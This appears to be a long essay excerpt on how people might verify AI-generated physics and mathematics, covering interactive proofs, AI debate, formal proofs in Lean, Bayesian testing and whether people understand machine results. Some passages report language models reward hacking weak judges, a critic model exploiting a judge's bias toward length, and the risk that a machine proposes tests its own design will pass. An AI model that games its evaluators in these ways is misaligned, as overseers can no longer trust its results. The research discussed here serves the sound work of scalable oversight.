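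A person can still find out by asking questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such procedures, called interactive proofs, in 1985. Suppose a machine claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The person secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, renames its dots at random and sends the result to the machine, which has to identify the original graph.

If the claim is true, the scrambled graph matches only one of the originals, and a powerful enough machine can always tell which. If the claim is false, the scrambled graph could equally well have come from either, so even a machine with unlimited computing power can only guess the result of the coin toss and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. A person who sees the machine pass all 20 can be almost certain that the graphs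 differ, but doesn't learn why.

Adi Shamir later proved that, through such questioning, a person with an ordinary computer can check a powerful machine's answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. A person can check still more by questioning two machines that cannot communicate, much as a detective learns more by questioning suspects in separate rooms. The machines may agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of one model would work, but the method fails if they can exchange messages during the questioning.

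These results assume that the checker makes no mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a person who makes mistakes and a model that sometimes answers a fair question badly. It proves an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model does, and a lower limit on the chance of accepting a true one. Extra rounds lower both limits, which strengthens the first guarantee but weakens the second. If a person carries out 99% of checks correctly and a single failed check means rejecting the claim, a true claim survives five rounds 95% of the time, but 20 rounds only 82% of the time.

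One of their examples is a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds invented for matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Suppose a machine gives C as the product of A and B, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the multiplication the ordinary way means multiplying a billion pairs of numbers. To use Freivalds's check, a person picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. The check needs only three million multiplications, and if C is wrong, it reveals the error at least half the time.

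Random checks work much less well when an answer may contain only one error. Zhang and colleagues also describe an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, the organiser would have to check 48 of them to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%. Similarly, one wrong sign can ruin a long derivation in physics, and a few spot checks would probably miss it. When the researchers had one language model question another about difficult science problems, the answers that survived the questioning were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

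Even a perfect interactive proof establishes only what follows from definitions. In the graph procedure, the person has both graphs and knows how the coin fell, so they can check each answer, but nobody has a copy of the laws of nature to check against. If a machine produced a theory in which gravity has an extra attraction at distances of a hundredth of a millimetre, it could answer every question about the mathematics correctly whether or not the attraction exists. Zhang and colleagues require every check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, and questions about the mathematics would have no chance of exposing this claim if it were false.

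### Letting machines argue

Many arguments in physics are too informal for a procedure like the one for graphs. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who could be a person or a weaker model. They hoped that exposing a false argument would be easier than defending one, so the honest side would usually win.

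Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges. They wrote true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The share of judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. When a single model argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy did not improve.

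Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so debate helped people but left them far from reliable. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support that claim.

Weaker models gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. When judges discussed their verdicts in groups of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong answer. In mixed groups, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

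*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results vary so much. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a second, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge did less of its own checking once the critic had responded, and relied more on the critic's word. The researchers acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

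If the same holds in physics, a useful critic would raise objections that a judge can test, such as "An observer moving at 0.6c would measure negative energy here." Anyone with the formula can check this by calculation. If the critic said only "This approach seems unnatural," the judge would have to decide whom to believe.

Debate can also go wrong when companies use it to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

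The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words or fewer, which may be enough for a school competition problem but is very little for a theory of gravity. Kenton and colleagues could measure all this only because they knew the correct answers, which nobody would know in a debate about undiscovered physics.

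### When the checkers share a mistake

If three reviewers each miss one mistake in ten and their oversights are independent, all three will miss only one mistake in a thousand. If they always miss the same mistakes, three reviewers are no better than one. Language models miss the same mistakes more often than people might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models, including newer ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

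Using models from different companies does not remove the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a test of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 graduate-level science questions. There were six that all four got wrong. That sample is small, and some of the questions may be faulty. But models from different companies learn from largely the same books and papers, so a mistake in the literature could easily mislead all of them.

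*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes one such mistake in a widely cited 2006 paper, which gives a condition for the stability of a theory with two Higgs fields. Tooby-Smith worked through the argument in Lean and found that the condition misses some borderline cases. A model that had learned the condition from the literature could have repeated it, and a second model could have confirmed it. Lean's kernel doesn't rely on the literature, so it would accept only a complete argument.

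### Reading the assumptions and letting Lean check the rest

In formalised physics, people write the assumptions of an argument in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and the program checks everything that follows from them. Krippendorf and colleagues separate the question Lean can settle, whether the proof establishes the formal statement, from two it cannot: whether the statement expresses the physics that people meant, and whether the assumptions fit the real system.

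Krippendorf and colleagues give the example of a short proof that kinetic energy is never negative. The proof defines a particle by its velocity and a positive mass, and its kinetic energy as ½mv². Lean accepts the proof, but at 0.9c this definition gives less than a third of the particle's actual kinetic energy, because ½mv² is accurate only at speeds well below that of light. Lean doesn't detect the error because the code doesn't include the speed of light. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend writing down the range in which each definition applies and testing the definition against special cases whose answers are already known.

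Assumptions can also contradict one another, and then every statement follows from them, including false ones. To check a set of assumptions about warp drives, a person could ask the machine for an example of a spacetime that satisfies them all. Without an example, there might be no spacetime to which a theorem based on those assumptions applies. Oppenheim made this kind of complaint about Chandrasekaran's axioms.

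Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI systems are now very good at writing proofs but weaker at choosing definitions, which are harder to check automatically. They also worry that nobody reads AI-written code when it is produced so quickly and compiles without errors. Two of them have a stake in the subject, since Sarra works for a company that sells AI tools for formalisation and Tooby-Smith started Physlib, the main Lean library for physics.

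Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, measured how much a person has to read to check an AI agent's scientific work. They gave two AI agents four small scientific problems. Each agent proposed a model and its assumptions, derived an answer and proved in Lean that the answer followed from the assumptions. A scientist then read the assumptions and conclusions and could send them back. The table shows how many lines of each proof the scientist had to read, out of the total.

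| Problem | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour of the next ball from a box | 23 of 363 | 24 of 289 |
| Estimate the fish in a lake | 97 of 428 | 39 of 207 |
| Decide when to salt water so that it boils soonest | 41 of 329 | 27 of 273 |
| Predict how long coffee takes to cool | 25 of 115 | 16 of 273 |

Both agents got all four right, and the scientist had to read about 13% of the lines overall. But the scientist reviewed some of the problems five or six times before accepting them. The problems were easy enough for the researchers to recognise a sensible answer. The study did not measure how often a reviewer would accept a bad assumption.

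In the first problem, someone draws ten black balls from a box of 50, and the share of black balls in similar boxes averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With a common choice of distribution for the boxes, the probability that the next ball is black is 81.5% if the ten balls stay out and 84.4% if they go back in. Lean would accept a proof of either number, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the balls were put back.

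Reading the assumptions is not enough to verify a law of nature. Medvedev and colleagues point out that scientists generalise from observations to a theory, and no amount of data makes that step a deduction. Lean can check that a theory predicts a certain measurement, or that the data make the theory probable under a stated model of probability, but neither result proves the theory.

### Why a prediction counts for more than a fit

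By Bayes' rule, a measurement multiplies the odds on a theory by how many times more likely the result is if the theory is right than if it is wrong. Suppose physicists give a machine's theory one chance in a thousand. The theory predicts a quantity that nobody has measured, and its prediction covers 1% of the range where the value could otherwise be. The measurement should agree with the prediction about 95% of the time if the theory is right, allowing for experimental error, and 1% of the time by luck if it is wrong. A successful prediction therefore multiplies the odds by 95.

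| Measurements that agree | Predicted in advance, to 1% of the range | Predicted in advance, to 10% of the range | Theory revised until it agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 8.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Two | 90% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| Three | 99.9% | 46% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the machine already had the measurements and kept changing its theory until it matched them. A wrong theory would have matched too, so the agreement provides almost no evidence. For a similar reason, a vague prediction that comes true provides less evidence than a precise one.

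Timing matters because it affects these probabilities. Einstein calculated Mercury's drift after it had been measured, but he had nothing in his theory to adjust to fit the measurement, so a wrong theory would have been unlikely to match. This is much harder to be sure of with a language model. The physicist at Science 2.0 would ask whether the observation was in the training data, whether the developers used it to improve the model, and how many theories they tried before publishing the one that fitted. He would be convinced by a numerical prediction, with its uncertainty, that the developers published before anyone had the data.

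The record of a machine's predictions has to include the failures. A machine that makes a hundred predictions, each with a 1% chance of succeeding by luck, has a 63% chance of at least one success even if all its theories are wrong.

### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. The neutrinos had gone from CERN through 730 kilometres of rock to OPERA's detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds sooner, or 18 metres ahead. The uncertainty was only about 10 nanoseconds. The physicists had spent months looking for a mistake, and now asked others to help find one.

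Earlier data counted against the claim. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light-years away, and underground detectors caught some two dozen of its neutrinos a few hours before the light arrived. The neutrinos came first because the light took hours to break out of the collapsing star. If they had been as fast as OPERA's seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years early. This evidence was strong but not decisive, because OPERA's neutrinos had around a thousand times as much energy, and perhaps only very energetic neutrinos could travel faster than light.

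OPERA's physicists then repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, in case they had misjudged when the neutrinos left CERN. Twenty neutrinos again seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. But the second run used the same timing equipment as the first. Early in 2012 the physicists found that a loose fibre-optic cable had delayed the time signal from a GPS receiver to the detector's clock by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos look early. A clock that ran slightly fast had offset part of this error.

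Another experiment in the same mountain, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos from the same beam with its own equipment and found that their speed was consistent with the speed of light. OPERA and a neighbouring detector had also recorded some of the same cosmic-ray particles, and comparing the recorded times showed that OPERA's clock had been wrong since 2008. In May 2012, OPERA and three other experiments timed neutrinos from a new beam, and all four measured speeds that matched the speed of light within their margins of error.

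The original result had a statistical significance of six standard deviations, so the odds of getting it by chance were around one in a billion. That figure accounted for chance but not for an unnoticed fault, which was the main alternative explanation. Suppose that before the result, physicists had put the probability that neutrinos travel faster than light at one in a million, and the probability of a hidden timing fault large enough to produce the result at one in a thousand. Both explanations fitted the result about equally well, so a fault would still have been a thousand times more likely.

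### Checking a machine's warp drive

Suppose an AI system produces a design for a warp bubble with a radius of 10 metres and a wall 1 metre thick, moving at twice the speed of light. The design comes with a Lean proof that the metric solves Einstein's equations and a claim that the matter has positive energy everywhere. Every smooth metric solves Einstein's equations for some kind of matter, so checking should start with the claim about the matter.

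Anyone with the formula for the metric can compute the matter it requires. If the bubble resembled Alcubierre's, it would need negative energy equivalent to the mass of about 24 Jupiters, by Pfenning and Ford's estimate. Small numerical errors can change the sign of the energy density where it is close to zero. Le's program therefore differentiates the formula itself instead of estimating derivatives from neighbouring points, as is usual. It returns "inconclusive" when rounding errors could be larger than the answer.

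This check fails if the formula is missing, as it was for Lentz's drive. It also fails if the machine proposes to replace Einstein's equations. People would then have to calculate the matter from the new equations and test those equations separately.

**Testing the energy conditions.** If an AI claims that its warp drive satisfies the energy conditions, finding one observer who would measure negative energy refutes the claim. Confirming the claim is harder because, as Le notes, a search through observers that finds no violation does not prove that there is none. Le's algebraic test covers all observers at a given point, but a violation could still lie between the tested points. Ruling that out requires calculations that cover whole regions of the bubble wall.

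A design that fails the test may still be possible, because quantum fields also break these conditions, but the AI system then has to explain where the negative energy would come from. Even if a design passes, there may be no real material that could produce the bubble, which may also be unstable.

**Checking against existing data.** Suppose the machine's answer is that an undiscovered field supplies the negative energy. Engineers could shape the field into a bubble only if it interacted with something they can control, so it should also have effects that physicists could already have seen in accelerators or stars. The field must also leave the speed of light almost unchanged in ordinary space. In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from the same neutron-star collision arrived within two seconds of each other after travelling for about 130 million years, so their speeds differ by no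 more than a few parts in 10¹⁵.

The check is weak if the field has many adjustable numbers, because the machine could choose values that no known limit rules out. Agreement reached this way belongs in the last column of the table above.

A test of a warp drive could start with a small bubble instead of a ship. The bubble might have a radius of one metre and a wall 10 centimetres thick, and move at 30 centimetres per second. Light crossing it in the forward direction would gain about two nanometres on light outside, which a good laser instrument could easily measure. But by Pfenning and Ford's formula, even this bubble would need negative energy equivalent to about a million tonnes of mass.

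A better first test would be to weigh a speck of the matter itself. A sealed vessel that contained a millionth of a gram of negative mass would weigh that much less, which a sensitive balance could detect. Even that speck would have about 10¹⁷ times as much negative energy as there is between two one-square-metre Casimir plates a thousandth of a millimetre apart. The vessel could also seem lighter without any negative mass. If it swelled by one cubic millimetre, it would displace about a millionth of a gram more air and seem that much lighter.

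**A rival laboratory would need to repeat the experiment.** The developers would have to publish the recipe so that the rivals could make their own sample and measure it with their own balance, preferably by a different method as well. OPERA's second run reproduced the first run's false faster-than-light result because it used the same faulty timing equipment. A repeat would likewise add little evidence if the rivals used the same supplier, the same analysis software or the same AI system to interpret the results.

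All of these checks get weaker if the machine designs them. By Bayes' rule, a test is useful only if a false claim would probably fail it, and a machine may propose tests that its own design will pass. For example, it might test for negative energy using only observers in free fall, who would miss most of the violations in Rodal's design. This could happen without any intent to deceive. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to satisfy a weak judge because training rewarded whatever the judge accepted. Similarly, a person who cannot follow how a machine-designed detector works may not notice that it would report success whether or not the claim was true.

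One remedy is to test the detector on cases whose answers only people know. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO collaboration secretly moved the mirrors of its gravitational-wave detectors to imitate a passing wave. Their colleagues found the signal, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before they learned that it was false. For the warp drive, a person could toss a coin to decide which of two identical vessels gets the negative matter, ask the machine to identify it with its detector, and repeat the test with a new toss each time. If the detector is useless, the machine has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. This applies the graph procedure to nature, and it works because the person who filled the vessels knows the answer. Passing the test would show that the vessels differ, but the difference could still be something as ordinary as temperature.

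A faster-than-light signal would allow an even more direct test. Someone on Earth could toss a coin 20 times and send the results to a station on the Moon, which would send them straight back. Light takes about 2.56 seconds for the round trip, and a signal at 2c would take half that. If all 20 results came back correct in 1.3 seconds, guesswork would be a very unlikely explanation, because the chance of guessing them all is about one in a million. The test needs only one clock, which avoids the synchronisation of distant clocks that went wrong at OPERA, and a fault of a few dozen nanoseconds would make no difference.

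## What humans would know if machines made the discoveries

People can have a true answer without a good reason to believe it, or have a good reason to believe it without understanding why it is true. For example, if a signal made the round trip to the Moon in 1.3 seconds, about half the time light takes, people would be convinced that something had outrun light, but they would have no idea how.

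In the fifth century BC, Democritus held that matter consists of atoms. He was roughly right, but he had no evidence that could have persuaded a doubter. Kepler was in a better position in 1619, because his law of planetary periods fitted careful measurements, but he could not correctly explain it. Newton could. For a circular orbit, the Sun's gravity has to supply exactly the acceleration that keeps a planet on its circle:

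GM/a² = 4π²a/T², and therefore a³/T² = GM/4π²

Here M is the mass of the Sun. The planet's mass cancels out, so all the planets share one ratio. Jupiter's moons share a different ratio, set by Jupiter's mass. A more careful derivation includes the planet's pull on the Sun and shows that Kepler's law is off by about one part in a thousand for Jupiter.

The philosopher Henk de Regt has proposed that scientists have this kind of understanding of a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Newton could see at once that a heavier Sun would mean a shorter year.

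### A theory that nobody can follow

Suppose an AI system produces a theory of gravity in the form of a program containing a trillion numbers. The program correctly predicts what instruments would record for any arrangement of matter, even near black holes. Reading the numbers aloud at one a second would take about 32,000 years, and nobody can find a shorter description of the theory.

By assumption, people would have a true answer, and they could also gain good reason to trust it. If experimenters tested a thousand predictions chosen at random and all of them succeeded, they could be 95% confident that the program fails in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. But that figure wouldn't apply to cases unlike the ones they tested. Newton's theory of gravity also had a superb record before astronomers found that it didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. Thousands of successes with planets and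 pendulums would give only weak support to the program's prediction that a certain warp bubble would hold together.

People would also know that the program's theory was true without knowing what the theory was, much as someone can know that a sealed envelope holds the winning lottery number without knowing the number. They would fail de Regt's test, since they would have to run the program to find out anything.

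If a machine produced a complete theory as a program that no human could follow, physicists could still learn a lot by running it. They could change one mass at a time, or simulate weak gravity and recover Newton's law. People can understand Newton's theory without knowing relativity, and they might also find many other partial theories they can understand, each approximating the program within its own range.

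### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers began debating a similar case in mathematics when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 argument. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, surveyable (a person can read through and check it) and formalizable (it can be written in a formal language). Tymoczko accepted that the four-colour proof was convincing and formalizable, but not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime. He argued that mathematicians' confidence in the proof rested on facts about a machine, as confidence in an experiment rests on facts about the apparatus, and concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first that people knew from experience rather than by reasoning alone.

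Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician may produce a proof that Teller cannot follow, but that does not make it a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought the proof did have an empirical element, but not a new one, since anyone who does a long sum by hand also relies on a fallible process. Their view gained support in the 1980s, when a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the part of the proof that people had done by hand, though the theorem survived it. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only through experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

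These replies show that Tymoczko was wrong to treat length as a threat to certainty, or at least that the threat is manageable. He imagined a supercomputer reporting a proof, too long for anyone to understand, that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. Today several independent kernels could check such a proof. Mathematicians would still suspect a software fault for a while, for the same reason that physicists suspected a fault at OPERA.

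O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability, which Secco and Pereira use to sort out the dispute, is more useful for the question of understanding. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. Lean substitutes only for local surveyability. The five physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills theorem had good grounds for believing it, but no global view of its proof.

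Teller's reply helps less in physics. A proof that nobody can follow is still a proof, because the theorem follows from the axioms whether or not anyone sees how. A theory of nature has no comparable guarantee, so people who cannot follow it can rely only on its record of predictions.

### Trusting a machine and trusting a specialist

Nearly everyone who believes in general relativity takes it on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that scientists also take results on trust. His example was a particle physics measurement whose report had 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and some parts of it were beyond the expertise of most of them. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Hardwig found both conclusions uncomfortable, but he thought it was worse to conclude that nobody knew the result.

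If that is right, someone who trusts a machine's theory is not obviously worse off than someone who trusts a physicist's. Hardwig later wrote that an expert's word is only as good as the expert's honesty, competence, care, and sense of the limits of their own knowledge. Testers can measure a machine's competence far more thoroughly than a person's by giving it thousands of problems under controlled conditions. Its sense of its own limits is weaker, since models that reviewed their own faulty work in the invented worlds usually reported no errors.

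Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* points out that top chess engines make moves that grandmasters cannot fully understand, and that players accept these moves because the engines are so much better than they are. But every game tests a chess engine without extra work, while a theory of gravity would need a new experiment for each new kind of claim.

The larger difference is whether anyone understands the parts that others take on trust. In Hardwig's experiment, somebody understood the detector, somebody else understood the statistics, and each could answer the others' questions. Paul Humphreys, who studied computer simulation, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to whether it can be trusted. He called it essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for the person to know them. A weather forecast is opaque because no one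 could follow billions of arithmetical steps, but meteorologists understand the equations behind it. Nobody would understand the equations in the imagined theory of gravity, so if it began to fail, no specialist would know which part to suspect.

Some physicists are willing to accept a good deal of opacity. Malone's *AI's black box problem* (Physics World, July 2026) quotes David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow, who thinks it matters more that others can reproduce a result than that they can interpret the model behind it. Caterina Doglioni, who works on the ATLAS experiment, says that large review committees there check practically everything. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel suggests that people could verify a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. These checks would give people reasons to believe a result but would not tell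 them why it was true. Mario Krenn, the physicist whose program designed new gravitational-wave detectors, cares about that explanation. He expects that computers will fairly soon produce solutions physicists cannot understand, and calls this a "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). For him, the whole purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles.

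### What a proof is for

Mathematicians argued about this long before machines wrote proofs. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn urged mathematicians to separate speculation from proven results. One of their examples was William Thurston's conjecture about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces. Thurston had proved it in many cases but never published a full proof of those results.

Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the unease about the four-colour proof came much more from a desire to understand it than from doubts about whether the theorem was true. He compared measuring progress by counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

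People now often quote Thurston against machine proofs, but *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that they tend to forget he was defending his own work against a demand for more rigour. He deeply understood his spaces years before Grigori Perelman supplied a complete proof in 2002 and 2003. In 2026 mathematicians had the reverse problem, with complete proofs of theorems that nobody understood.

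Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that Thurston was too exceptional a mathematician to judge from his own case what others need. They also suggested that his analysis might suit other sciences better, because their tools for making results reliable are much weaker. In physics, understanding why a theory works is often part of the evidence for it, or at least helps theorists find tests it might fail. Losing that understanding would therefore do more harm to physics than to mathematics.

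Henry Yuen, a quantum information researcher, has described what it is like to receive a proof without the understanding. One of OpenAI's ten results in August 2026 settled a problem he had left open in 2016. The problem concerns games in which two players cooperate but cannot communicate, though they may share entangled particles. When they play many games at once, they see all the questions together and can coordinate their answers across games. So if their best chance of winning one game is 90%, their best chance of winning 100 at once is not necessarily 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Yuen had proved that the chance falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of games. OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially.

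Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". He thinks he might need only an afternoon to check the calculations, but he still would not know why anyone would have tried this approach, whether some broader theory makes it obvious, or what else it could prove. He asked ChatGPT these questions for about an hour and found the answers frustrating. The paper presenting the proof explained routine preliminaries at length, but put the crucial idea deep in its fourth section without comment.

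### Whether some truths are closed to people

Yuen expects to understand his proof eventually. The imagined theory of gravity differs from the proof only if human minds are incapable of understanding it, and philosophers disagree about whether such a limit is possible.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand any explanation. A computer that can run any program can do anything another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are similarly universal because people can create new explanations about any subject. If so, a cleverer machine would differ from a person only in speed and memory, which people can extend with paper, computers and perhaps one day implants.

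Colin McGinn holds that human minds have another kind of limit. In a 1989 paper he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it understand that theory. Rats cannot grasp everything monkeys can, and monkeys cannot grasp electrons, so he saw no reason to expect humans to grasp everything. His main example is how brains produce consciousness. We learn about consciousness by introspection and about brains by observation, and he argues that neither method could give us a concept that connects the two. Noah Smith makes a simpler version of the point in Noahpinion, comparing people facing some machine discoveries to a dog facing quantum mechanics.

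Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, whereas people understand the questions McGinn thinks they can never answer. This weakens the comparison with animals but does not show that every question we can ask has an answer we can grasp. Deutsch's argument has a gap too, because a person with enough paper could carry out every step of the trillion-number program by hand and understand nothing about gravity. Being able to follow any computation is local surveyability, and his argument also needs global surveyability. He has to assume that the program has a shorter explanation, or that people with larger memories could take in the long one.

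The results of 2026 do not settle whether some discoveries are beyond human understanding, but they contain no clear case of one. Parisi and Zamponi understood Claude's jamming proof once they saw it. Yuen thinks the techniques in his proof are probably familiar to specialists in neighbouring fields. Length, poor writing and unfamiliar combinations of known ideas hindered people. AI systems that know all of human mathematics will produce such combinations, so a result that no specialist can follow today is weak evidence that nobody ever will.

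The science fiction writer Ted Chiang considered what scientists would do if McGinn were right. His story *The Evolution of Human Science*, which *Nature* published in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Parents have chosen a treatment that makes their children "metahumans", who are far more intelligent and share their findings by a digital link that ordinary brains cannot use. The journal has received no original research for 25 years. Human scientists interpret metahuman publications, which reach them in simplified translations, or take apart metahuman inventions to see how they work. The editorial defends this as real science because it adds to what humans know. It also suggests that human readers may notice uses the metahumans overlooked, such as a therapy that would let ordinary people raise their intelligence step by step.

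Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), by Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, takes an optimistic view of much the same prospect. If aliens arrived knowing everything, scientists might spend generations learning what they knew. Kempes and Krakauer note that more people play chess now than before machines outclassed them. This comparison is more reassuring to people who do science for its own sake than to anyone who has to decide whether to board a ship that a machine designed.

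### Believing that one understands

People may also fail to notice what they are missing. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that AI tools can give scientists several illusions. Researchers may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do because a tool they trust gives good answers. They may think they are testing every plausible idea when they are testing only those that suit the tool. And they may treat the tool as neutral, although it reflects its training data and its makers' choices. The more scientists use the same few systems, the fewer people are left who would notice these mistakes.

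Psychologists have evidence for the first of these illusions, though from before language models. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented phenomena, such as glowing rocks, to volunteers. People who read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon rated their own understanding of it slightly higher, although they had learned none of the explanation. The effect went away when the explanation was secret. The volunteers apparently counted knowledge as partly their own if they could access it. A physicist with a model that answers any question about gravity might do the same.

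Fluent explanations make the problem worse, because a model's account of an answer need not match how it got there. In one small example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a correct central-charge formula at the end of a calculation that did not lead to it. The Transmitter describes a related difficulty in neuroscience, where artificial neural networks can predict the activity of brain cells but are as hard to understand as the brain itself.

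De Regt's test offers some protection against a false sense of understanding. Someone who has read an explanation can try to predict a new case before asking the machine. If they predict no better than they did before reading it, the explanation gave them little more than a feeling of understanding.

### Explanations that work for human readers

Been Kim and her colleagues at Google DeepMind used a test of this kind with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Four grandmasters first tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate ideas in AlphaZero's play that human games lacked. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and tried new positions that used the same ideas. All four improved. Vzglyad's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on the same book excerpt, explains that Kim kept only ideas that a weaker network could learn. She was looking for ideas in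 the zone of proximal development, the teachers' term for what a student can learn with help.

This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine that outclasses them, although only four players took part. It is harder to say how much they understood. Their comments suggested that they partly saw the point of the moves. But Kim accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, and that a scientist would want to explain a method to colleagues as well as use it.

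Krenn suggests using tools, possibly other AI systems, to break an incomprehensible solution into pieces that people can manage. The best precedent in physics is the method of creating entanglement that he and his colleagues learned from their program Melvin, but Melvin's designs had a few dozen parts at most. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Logan Wright of Yale, who lets Claude control laser pulses aimed at rubidium atoms, expects AI to soon design experiments that humans cannot comprehend.

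Shorter proofs can help too, up to a point. In 1997 four mathematicians published a new proof of the four-colour theorem that needed only 633 arrangements of countries, about a third as many as the original. It still relies on a computer, and nobody has since found a proof that a person could check alone. Other people will probably shorten Levent Alpöge's Riemann proof, but that may not make it readable.

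Clear writing may be easier to get, since companies can train models to produce it. Nichol Furey, a mathematical physicist in Berlin, tells Malone that AI systems write for their readers better than human authors often do. Yuen found the opposite. Both may be right, because a model can draw on many good explanations of a known theory but has none for a new idea.

Referees can at least judge how well a proof is explained. In First Proof, an independent evaluation of models on ten research problems, specialists assessed each proof's exposition as well as its correctness. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that seven of the ten solutions reached the standard of a publishable paper. A laboratory that expected this kind of review would have a reason to improve its writing, which a Lean check alone does not provide.

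### Too many results, and too few people who can question them

Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, thinks the danger is that proofs will arrive faster than people can absorb them. AI shortens the time from an open problem to a written proof, but it does much less to speed up reading the proof, connecting it with other work and teaching it. OpenAI's October release contained 372 groups of results. If a specialist needed a month to absorb each group, the whole release would take 31 years of work.

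Collas recalls that one person once had a similar effect. In the 1970s, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject. Thurston believed that plenty remained to be discovered, but people left because they thought he would discover it first, so fewer people came to understand the subject.

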